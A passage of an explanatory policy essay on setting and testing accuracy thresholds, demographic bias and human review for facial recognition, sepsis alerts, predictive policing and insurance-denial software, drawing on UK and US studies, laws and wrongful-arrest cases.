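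A hypothetical hospital admits 10,000 patients, 200 of whom develop sepsis. It can set its alert software to either of two thresholds. The last column shows a program that never alerts, for comparison.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Never alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Specificity | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| Sepsis cases flagged | 120 | 80 | 0 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 80 | 120 | 200 |
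| False alerts | 980 | 294 | 0 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 11% | 21% | – |
| Share of all patients classified correctly | 89% | 96% | 98% |

At the lower threshold, 60 percent of the 200 sick patients gives 120 correct alerts, but 10 percent of the 9,800 others gives 980 false ones. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

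The bottom row would be the worst guide for a regulator, since it improves as the software misses more patients.

The better threshold depends on how much of a burden false alerts are. The lower one catches 40 more patients but produces 686 more false alerts, or about 17 for each extra patient. If a nurse needs ten minutes to check an alert (also an invented figure), catching each extra patient takes about three more hours of nursing time. Many hospitals would accept that for an illness that can kill within hours. A ward with too few nurses might not, because the false alerts would delay care for other patients and staff might start to ignore alerts.

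The same arithmetic applies to live facial recognition. Suppose a camera scans 50,000 passers-by, recognises 90 percent of the wanted people among them, and raises one false alert per 6,000 faces. These figures are also invented. The camera will raise about eight false alerts. If 20 wanted people walk past, it will also raise 18 correct alerts, so about 68 percent of its alerts will be correct. If only two do, about 18 percent will be correct.

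The software is equally good in both places, and about eight innocent people face a possible stop in each. The places differ in how much the police gain and how far an officer should trust an alert. A limit on the false positive rate protects passers-by, but a deployment is worthwhile only if the police have good reason to expect wanted people at the location. The rules on where police may put cameras therefore also affect how often the alerts are correct.

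Two British trials came close to this comparison. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. The Metropolitan Police also reported one false alert among almost half a million faces in Croydon, but credits those cameras with 173 arrests. *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*, by the campaign group Statewatch, notes that the Met published its Croydon results without the full evaluation. If both counts are right, the false alert rate was about 80 times lower than in the invented example, but it still did not predict whether the cameras would be useful.

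Small deployments can prove very little about errors. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) gives official figures for the first three deployments at the Welsh port of Holyhead, which scanned 3,571 faces and produced one alert, which was correct. When a test of *n* cases finds no errors, a common statistical rule of thumb is that the true error rate could still be as high as 3 divided by *n*, or about one in 1,200 here. A force would need to scan about 18,000 faces without a false alert to show that its false alert rate was below one in 6,000.

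Lawmakers have mostly avoided fixed numbers. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to state their accuracy measures in the instructions. This lets the standard vary between uses, but a developer could choose a measure that makes its system look good, and a small police force may not notice that others are missing.

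### The Police National Database threshold

British police use Cognitec software to search for faces in the Police National Database. It ranks custody photographs by how closely they resemble the person in the search image. Without a similarity threshold, it always returns someone's photograph, even if police have never arrested that person.

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, to test the software, and *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results. The testers photographed 401 volunteers, mostly from acting agencies, and added their pictures to about 180,000 real custody photographs. They ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people whose photographs they had left out. Any match above the threshold in the second group was a false positive.

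| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman who was not in the database returned a false match 9.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for a White woman and 0.4 percent for a Black man. The exact ratios are uncertain because the test included only 60 Black women, whose true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 15 percent, and because the rates for White people rest on very few errors. But the gap between the groups is far too large to be due to chance.

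These errors endanger people whose custody photographs are in the database, rather than the person in the submitted image, because a false match can make someone in the database a suspect.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to the journalists Mark Wilding and Daniel Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the UK's forces, ordered a higher threshold, which cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 percent to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the NPCC reversed the change.

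The less biased setting lasted only weeks, though accounts of the dates differ slightly. Wilding and Boffey put the reversal in the month after the increase. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, found that the NPCC told chief constables about the increase in November 2024 and lowered the setting later that month, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

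At about 25,000 searches a month, the drop means that roughly 10,500 more searches a month returned no one. The percentages cannot show how many of the lost leads were correct. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 percent of correct matches, but the volunteers' photographs were mostly clear, and a blurred CCTV image of the right person may score much lower. HMICFRS found that the higher threshold reduced both false positives and successful matches.

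The police could have settled the question by rerunning the searches from a few hundred old cases, at both thresholds, where they had since identified the suspect. Losing 200 of 300 correct matches at the higher threshold would have strongly supported their complaint, while losing only 20 would have suggested that most of the missing leads were false matches. The NPCC documents record that the change "had a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness", but this seems to be based on how many leads officers received.

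Pete Fussey, who once independently reviewed the Met's use of facial recognition, asked whether the technology becomes useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. That is a fair challenge to the decision, but a correct lead can matter a great deal to a victim, and a threshold that discarded most correct leads would do real harm.

The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test gives the chance of finding the right person at the police setting as over 99 percent. Comparing this with the laboratory's results suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

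### The Home Office's reply and the replacement software

When the Home Office published the results in December 2025, it stressed that software does not make the decision. A trained operator looks at every possible match, then an investigating officer checks it and must look for independent evidence that supports it. Police had reissued their training and guidance. The government had also bought a new algorithm and asked HMICFRS to inspect how forces used the old one.

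Manual checks can reduce errors without removing the bias. Suppose, hypothetically, that operators reject 95 percent of false matches in every group. Far fewer innocent people would become suspects, but if a Black woman was 100 times as likely as a White woman to be falsely matched before the check, she would still be 100 times as likely afterwards. To remove the bias, the checks would have to catch a larger share of false matches in the groups that have more of them, and nothing in the Home Office's reply suggests that they do.

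Evidence of actual harm is limited. According to the NPCC documents, no force had reported a wrongful arrest from a search of the database by November 2025, and HMICFRS could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. But Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* describes a man arrested for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited, after retrospective facial recognition software confused him with another person of South Asian heritage. One mistake cannot show that the bias was responsible, and few forces kept records good enough to find a pattern.

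Emily Keaney, deputy commissioner of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), said in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the office had heard of the bias only the week before. She called this disappointing because the office had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year. The elected commissioners who oversee local forces responded that policing "cannot be left to mark its own homework", according to Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance*.

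Upgrading the old software might have helped sooner. Police were using version 5.5 when 5.9 was already available, and the developer, Cognitec, said its upgrades had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec has an interest in saying so, but the Home Office could have tested the claim on the same photographs.

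Idemia developed the replacement. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the algorithm made no errors on the same photographs at thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981 on its own scale. Differences between groups reappeared outside that range. The algorithm returned more false matches for people under 42 than for older people at a much lower threshold, and it found 95.3 percent of Black men but only 90.2 percent of Black women at a much higher one.

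The new software therefore has a wide safe range, while the old one had almost none. But a perfect score suggests that the test was too easy to reveal the errors police will encounter in practice. The laboratory searched about 180,000 photographs, while the national database holds about 19 million, and every extra photograph adds another chance of a close resemblance. In November 2026, the Home Office said forces could start using the new algorithm from 2027, more than two years after police chiefs learned of the bias.

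### Who should choose the threshold

The laboratory could tell the NPCC what each threshold would do, but how many innocent people it is acceptable to list for each additional suspect found is a policy decision. The police made that decision privately, under pressure from the forces that wanted more leads.

Police should have a say in setting thresholds because they know how useful a lead is and how much time they have to check it. But they should not decide alone, because they benefit from extra leads while other people are harmed by false matches. Yet the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test leaves later changes to the national settings to policing "as a matter of operational policy". Forces that found the new software too cautious could ask for a lower threshold, as they did in 2024.

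Parliament cannot sensibly write the threshold into law. A score of 0.80 in Cognitec's software has no equivalent on Idemia's scale, and any number would be out of date after the next upgrade. Parliament could instead limit outcomes, such as by setting a maximum false positive rate for every demographic group, and let a regulator find the threshold that meets the limit for each product and type of image.

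Several British groups want an independent body in this role. *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use*, by Oswald, McCartney and colleagues, proposes that police use only pre-certified technology for high-risk activities, under statutory standards for scientific evaluation. The legal reform charity JUSTICE wants an independent body to set the rules on bias and testing, and wants police to publish how well their systems perform for each demographic group. Either proposal would have made the 2024 reversal harder, because a force asking for a lower threshold would have had to show its evidence to someone outside policing.

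A distant regulator may choose one cautious threshold for every case, even though some searches justify a longer list of candidates. Officers looking for an abducted child may reasonably want 200 candidates to check by hand, but a list that long would not be justified for a stolen bicycle. A regulator could allow a lower threshold for named emergencies, as long as police record each use and a second person checks the list. That would be safer than lowering the threshold for every search to help the few that need it.

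The government's November 2026 plan would require independent tests for bias by age, gender and race, and its new watchdog would advise on standards. The announcement does not mention thresholds. If the new law also omits them, a police force could pass the tests at one threshold and then use another.

In healthcare, the rules for setting thresholds should depend on the tool. A hospital bears some of the consequences of both missed sepsis cases and false alarms, so it can reasonably set its own alert threshold if it records its reasons. An insurer may save money by raising the score required for automatic approval, so regulators should require insurers to report such changes and their effect on approval rates.

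### Testing with local data

Hospitals learned from the Epic Sepsis Model how far a developer's figures can differ from results on the ward. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, which was built by Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 admissions at the University of Michigan's hospital.

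The researchers first measured how well Epic's scores separated patients with sepsis from those without it. The usual measure, the area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Epic had reported figures between 0.76 and 0.83, but they found 0.63.

At the threshold examined, the tool flagged 18 percent of all patients and still missed 67 percent of those who developed sepsis. Only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It identified 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics, which was 7 percent of all sepsis cases. That last figure is the most useful because it comes closest to measuring what the tool added to the doctors' judgement.

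Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to adjust the model to their own patients before using it. That is a better defense of the model than of the rules under which hospitals bought it, since nothing required hospitals to adjust the model or check the result.

In a later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) looked only at scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a test for suspected serious infection. The tool did no better than chance on those scores. It had apparently been picking up signs that doctors were already worried. A test should therefore count only predictions made before staff act.

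Police tests have the same weakness when they use better images than officers do. The British laboratory tests used volunteers' photographs from good cameras and phones, and the National Physical Laboratory (2026) reused that 2022 collection to test a live system from Corsight. This makes products easy to compare, but the collection contains no CCTV footage. The type of image can matter more than the choice of product. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale* reports that in American government tests, Idemia's latest algorithm missed 0.05 percent of people when comparing one mugshot with others, and 7.5 percent when comparing a profile view with mugshots.

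Essex Police commissioned a more realistic test from University of Cambridge researchers, who sent 188 actors past working cameras in the town of Chelmsford and published their results in March 2026. The system recognised only about half of the people on the watchlist, according to Wilding and Booth. False positives were very rare. An ordinary deployment could not have shown how many people the system missed, because nobody knows which wanted people walked past undetected.

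Smaller organisations will struggle to test accuracy alone. To estimate sensitivity to within about 10 percentage points, a hospital needs about 100 sepsis cases, which means 5,000 admissions if 2 percent of admitted patients have sepsis. While it collects these cases, it can record the software's scores without showing them to staff. Hospitals with few admissions would do better to pool their results with similar hospitals than to rely on a handful of cases each.

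### Testing against the right target

Software can predict its target accurately and still do harm if the target is wrong. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the care-management algorithm that underrated Black patients' needs because it used past spending as a stand-in for need. The study compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital.

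The algorithm predicted costs, its stated task, about equally well for Black and White patients, so testing those predictions would have revealed little wrong. But among patients who scored high enough for automatic enrolment in the extra-help programme, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than White patients. Removing this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

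The researchers worked with the developer to change the target to a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost, which reduced the bias by 84 percent. Almost nothing else in the software had to change. A regulator could easily catch this problem by asking developers what their software predicts and how that differs from what the deployer wants to know.

Place-based crime prediction has a related problem, because police records reflect where officers found crime as well as where it happened. *To Predict and Serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) applied a published crime-prediction algorithm to police records of drug offences in Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent officers mainly to poorer neighbourhoods with large Black and Hispanic populations, although survey estimates suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city.

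Patrols can then make the records less accurate. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but one has slightly more on record. The software sends more officers there, they find more offences, and the software then sends even more officers. Ensign and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, showed mathematically that patrols can end up almost entirely in one district even when crime rates are similar. Including crimes that residents report weakens the effect but does not eliminate it.

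Sellers of these systems have replied that they leave out drug offences and rely on crimes such as burglary, which victims usually report. That is a good partial answer. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham et al., 2018) found that algorithm-directed patrols in Los Angeles did not significantly change the racial mix of people arrested. However, the study compared these patrols with ones directed by human analysts, so both could have shared the same bias. Two of the researchers had co-founded PredPol, which sold such software.

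A test for crime maps should compare the predictions with information that patrols do not influence much, such as victim surveys or emergency calls. The AI Act requires developers to guard against feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn. But most crime maps fall outside that category, so the requirement does not apply to them, even though they are one of the clearest cases for it.

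### Results for each group

An average can hide poor performance for one group. In the database test, the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.80 was 5.5 percent for Black men and women combined, but much lower for the men and much higher for the women. Testers need results for each combination of sex and ethnicity, with enough people in each to make the results reliable.

Bias can also run in different directions in different products. The old database software was less likely to find Black people at a strict threshold, but the Essex cameras were significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, told Wilding and Booth that a Black offender therefore had a greater chance of being identified. Four of the six people misidentified were also Black, although only a quarter of the participants were. If errors were equally likely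 for everyone, four or more of the six would be Black only about 4 percent of the time. This suggests a bias in the errors too, but six people is a small sample.

The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) records that Essex had paused its cameras after identifying the risks. The force later said it had revised its procedures after work with the developer and a further academic assessment, and was confident enough to resume. The local test had changed what the police did, whereas the laboratory's findings had done so only briefly in 2024.

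Essex could act before most forces because it had commissioned the study itself. The Met's ten live trials between 2016 and 2019 used a threshold of 0.55. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Greater public understanding and oversight still required over police use* (2023) reports that later tests found no significant differences between groups at 0.6 or above, but worse results for Black people below 0.6. Proper testing would probably have ruled out 0.55 before the Met tried it on the public.

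A rule also has to specify which rate should be equal across groups, because an imperfect system usually cannot equalise all of them. In a hypothetical example, a sepsis tool has 60 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity for both older and younger patients, and sepsis affects 4 percent of the older group and 1 percent of the younger. About 20 percent of alerts for older patients would be correct, but only about 6 percent for younger ones. Equalising those shares would require a different alert threshold for each group, and sensitivity and specificity would then differ between the groups.

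For facial recognition, the false positive rate matters most, since it measures how often the system wrongly flags people who have done nothing to attract suspicion. For a programme that offers extra care, the better test is whether patients with equal needs have an equal chance of receiving it. A regulator that asks only for "no bias" lets developers choose whichever comparison suits their product.

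Even if the software has equal error rates across racial groups, more Black people will appear among the false matches if officers submit more images of Black suspects. The National Physical Laboratory calculated that the mix of people police search for can affect who appears in the results more than the software's own bias does. Police should therefore publish the searches they run as well as the test results.

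### Comparison with current practice and trials

The best test compares what happens with the system and without it. A tool's benefit depends on how well staff do without it as well as on its accuracy, because staff may be tired or may already know what it would add. The Swedish mammography trial could show a benefit because it assigned women at random to screening with or without AI.

There is now similar evidence for sepsis alerts. Arabi and colleagues (2025), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, tested an alert in 45 wards of five Saudi hospitals, with about 60,000 patients. The alert first ran silently, and the wards then switched it on in random order. After adjustment for other differences, patients were 15 percent less likely to die in hospital within 90 days when staff could see the alerts.

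The alert used three simple signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion) and did not involve AI. A crude tool can evidently save lives if it prompts staff to act, and a developer selling a complex model should have to show that it does better. The result may not transfer to hospitals where staff already respond quickly, which is another reason to test locally.

Studies without random assignment are weaker evidence, but they can still be informative. *Prospective, Multi-Site Study of Patient Outcomes After Implementation of the TREWS Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System for Sepsis* (Adams et al., 2022) examined the Johns Hopkins system from which Bayesian Health's product grew. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed the alert within three hours. But staff may have responded faster to patients whose illness was easier to recognise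 and treat, a possibility that random assignment would have ruled out.

The few trials of crime prediction in policing have had mixed results. Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood (2014), in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*, compared randomly chosen police districts in Louisiana and found no significant reduction in property crime. The trial was small and commanders used the predictions differently, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Mohler and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, found that an algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as human analysts did, and that patrols based on it reduced crime by an average of 7.4 percent. PredPol's founders were among the researchers, so an independent trial would be more convincing.

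Base rates also matter when judging the best-known failure of predictive policing. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (Sankin and Mattu, 2023) compared 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with the crimes recorded there. Fewer than 100 matched, a success rate below half a percent. Serious crime on any one block during any one shift is rare, so even a useful forecast would usually be wrong. The success rate would be more informative if compared with that of blocks chosen at random or by an experienced officer.

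Police forces have continued to use crime prediction despite the thin evidence for it. *Automated Racism* (Amnesty International UK, 2025) found that almost three quarters of British police forces had used some form of it. Forces that already have the software could still run a fair comparison by letting the algorithm choose patrol areas on randomly selected days and their own analysts choose them on the others.

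## Making human review effective

Even well-tested software makes mistakes, and most rules rely on a person to catch them. Skilled and careful reviewers often miss these mistakes, so rules have to address the conditions reviewers work under as well as require their signature.

### Human oversight in the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, which takes effect with the other high-risk duties from December 2027, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article also calls for designs that help reviewers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make a person doubt it. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training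 and authority.

These duties are hard to enforce because the Act sets no minimum time per case and no test of whether reviewers notice errors. A developer could argue that an override button and a warning in the manual are enough.

A deployer of remote biometric identification may not act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. But if legislators consider the second check disproportionate, EU or national law can waive it in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to detention.

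A second check helps most when it is independent of the first. Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts 20 percent of false facial recognition matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only 4 percent. If the second reviewer simply adopts the first one's answer, the figure stays near 20 percent. Even reviewers who work separately will tend to make the same mistakes, because software that searches millions of photographs returns the closest lookalikes, and those that fool one person are likely to fool another.

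The Act also forbids police from making a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on a match from stored images. How much this protects people depends on what other evidence police must have, which the Act does not specify.

### State laws on medical-necessity denials

California's SB 1120, in effect since January 1, 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history. The software may not base its output solely on data about groups of patients, a rule aimed at tools that predict one patient's needs from other patients' records.

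Several states have followed, with different wording.

| State | Law and start date | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 1120, January 2025 | Only a licensed clinician may deny, delay or change care for lack of medical necessity |
| Texas | SB 815, September 2025 | Reviewers may not use an automated system to make a denial, "wholly or partly" |
| Maryland | HB 820, October 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or change care; insurers report whether AI played a part in denials |
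| Nebraska | LB 77, January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for a denial |
| Arizona | HB 2175, July 2026 | A medical director must personally review each denial and use independent judgement |

Nebraska's wording is the easiest to satisfy because an insurer can say that the clinician's signature is a second basis for the decision. The Texas wording is the strictest as written. It could cover a denial that a doctor wrote after reading a misleading software summary, although the law allows software for administrative support.

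Arizona's law seems the most useful because it regulates the doctor's work instead of the software, so an insurer cannot avoid it by switching tools. But none of these laws sets a minimum time for each review, and federal law prevents most of them from applying to Medicare Advantage and self-insured employer plans.

### Experiments on automation bias

In a 2023 *JAMA* study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases and X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely each of three possible causes was. On their own, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. Predictions from a sound model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Predictions from a deliberately biased model, which for example rated pneumonia as likely in very old patients regardless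 of their X-rays, lowered it by 11.3 points.

About half of the clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the prediction. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, although this information should have helped them spot the biased model. The drop was slightly smaller than for the other clinicians, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A hospital can use these figures to estimate how often a model can be wrong before it does more harm than good. If clinicians gain 2.9 points on cases with sound predictions and lose 11.3 points on cases with biased ones, the gains and losses cancel out when about 20 percent of predictions are biased. This is only a rough guide, since real errors differ from those in the experiment.

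Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, but not enough to make their review reliable. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20 percent of the time and the most experienced 45 percent.

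Training doesn't solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. All of them could consult a chatbot's advice on six cases, but for half of the doctors the researchers had planted errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the others.

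All three experiments used test cases, so nobody was at risk if a doctor was careless, and the researchers planted far more errors than good software would make. Both features may exaggerate the effect. But the doctors knew that somebody was studying their answers, while an insurer's reviewer may have a long queue and nobody watching, so the effect could also be larger in practice.

People who check face recognition results also make many errors. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White and colleagues (2015) asked people to pick the right person from the lists of candidates that such software returns. Students were wrong more than half the time with adult faces, and passport officers who used the software at work did no better. Specialist examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate.

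In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2023) showed people pairs of faces, each with a verdict from a system that was right more than 90 percent of the time. People did better with the verdicts than without them, but worse than the system alone. They overruled many of its correct answers and often accepted its wrong ones, even on pairs that most people judge correctly without help.

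### When reviewers improve the result

Human review can still add a lot. *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) found that combining one forensic examiner's rating with the best algorithm's was more accurate than combining two examiners' ratings. The examiner and the algorithm judged the faces independently, whereas Carragher and Hancock's participants saw the algorithm's verdict first. That probably explains much of the difference in results, although the examiners were also better at the task.

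*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Working together helped when the people were better at the task than the AI. A reviewer is therefore most useful when they know something the software does not. An insurer's doctor can phone the patient's doctor, and a detective can find out where a suspect was on the day of the crime. A reviewer who only rechecks the same data adds much less.

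Asking reviewers for their own answer first also seems to help. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared designs that made people stop and think, for instance by having them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, with designs that only explained the suggestion. The first kind reduced overreliance, but people liked those designs less. A deployer that chooses software based on staff preference may therefore choose the wrong design.

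Reviewers also need to keep their skills. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had started using AI to find bowel growths that can become cancer. In colonoscopies performed without the AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterwards.

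The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, reviewers get worse at catching the software's errors the longer they use it. A deployer could protect against this cheaply by giving reviewers some cases without AI output, which would also show whether their accuracy is falling.

### Cigna's bulk denials

In 2022, doctors at the insurer Cigna reportedly denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The figures come from *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by Rucker of the news service The Capitol Forum and Miller and Armstrong of the newsroom ProPublica, who had seen internal company documents. Cigna's software, PxDx, checked whether each test or procedure was on the list the company accepted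 for the patient's diagnosis. Doctors then signed the denials for those that weren't, in batches.

Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool used for common, inexpensive procedures to pay doctors faster. The company also said that the check happens after treatment, so it cannot deny anyone care. That timing makes the review less urgent, but the patient may still have to pay the bill. A few seconds may be enough to confirm that a billing code is missing, but not to decide whether a particular patient needed a test. The dispute is largely about which of these the doctors were doing.

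Members sued in a California federal court in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others continue. The members asked for a class of 3 million people in October 2026. The judge has not decided whether the reviews were unlawful.

A law that only required a doctor's signature would have changed nothing at Cigna, since doctors signed every denial. California's SB 1120 requires the reviewer to consider the patient's history, which would be harder to do in the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on the average case. The law also covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so an insurer could not avoid it by arguing that its software was too simple to count as AI.

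### Angela Lipps's arrest

More people handle a criminal case than an insurance claim, but that did not protect Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee. In April and May 2025, a woman used fake identification to withdraw money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photo from a fake ID through Clearview AI, which searches billions of images taken from the internet, and passed the result to Fargo detectives. *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* (Sottile, 2026) reports that a judge signed a warrant for Lipps on July 1.

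TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that US marshals arrested her at gunpoint on July 14 while she was babysitting. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before being transferred to North Dakota. There her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee, more than 1,200 miles away, at the time of the crimes. Prosecutors dropped the charges on December 23, and she was released the next day. These dates put her time in custody at 163 days, though news reports often give it as six months.

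The false match may not account for all of that time. Gulf News, citing court records, reports that part of her detention in Tennessee also involved probation violations over earlier, unrelated conduct. Fargo police told Sottile that they could not determine whether this or a fight against extradition had kept her there. Neither explanation applies to her 55 days in North Dakota. According to Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026), Fargo police say they learned only on December 5 that she was in the local jail, and they did not interview her until December 19.

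Lipps sued the city and Detective Lucas Heck for $10 million in September 2026. According to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, she alleges that she did not look like the woman in the bank's surveillance video and that no witness had identified her. She also alleges that Heck did not tell the court that the match came from the photo on the fake ID, or that such matches are only leads.

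Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, said in March that detectives had wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also sent the surveillance photos for a search. He apologised to the community but not to Lipps, according to *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026). Prosecutors dropped the charges without prejudice, which allows them to file the charges again.

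In their answer to the lawsuit, the city and Heck deny that he presented the match as a positive identification or failed to investigate further. They say investigators also used other methods. But they admit that the department had no written policy or in-house training on facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. No court has yet decided which account is right.

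A prosecutor and a judge reviewed the case before the arrest, and Zibolski at first cited these reviews in the department's defence. But the prosecutor and judge relied on what the detective had told them. Another reviewer who sees the same account is unlikely to find an error if the account omits the evidence of it.

After the case, Fargo issued a temporary directive. Commanders must approve and track each use of facial recognition, and only state or federal bodies may run the searches, according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026). The directive would have stopped detectives from using the West Fargo search. The reported terms do not specify what other evidence an officer needs before asking for a warrant, which seems the larger omission.

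### Evidence that depends on the match

Police in the United States are known to have wrongly arrested at least 15 people, including Lipps, after a false match, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (June 2026). The true number is probably higher, since a suspect may never learn that software was involved. There is also no reliable count of correct arrests that began with a match, so nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases.

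The second piece of evidence police found often came from the facial recognition match itself. In St. Louis, investigators searched with a blurred image of a masked attacker, taken from above, and the software returned Christopher Gatlin among the candidates. They then showed his photo, with five others, to the victim, who had a brain injury and had repeatedly said that he could not remember his attackers. The victim first leaned toward another man. An officer then encouraged him to consider features such as complexion, and he eventually chose Gatlin.

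Gatlin spent about 17 months in jail. In February 2024 a judge threw out the identification because officers had not followed accepted procedure, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit*.

A photo lineup held after a facial recognition match would be weak evidence even if the officers ran it perfectly. The software picks people because they look like the suspect, so a witness may well pick the same person for the same reason. Lawyers for Robert Dillon, a Florida crabber who says police arrested him over a crime in a city he had never visited, make this argument in his lawsuit, according to Jacksonville Today (2026).

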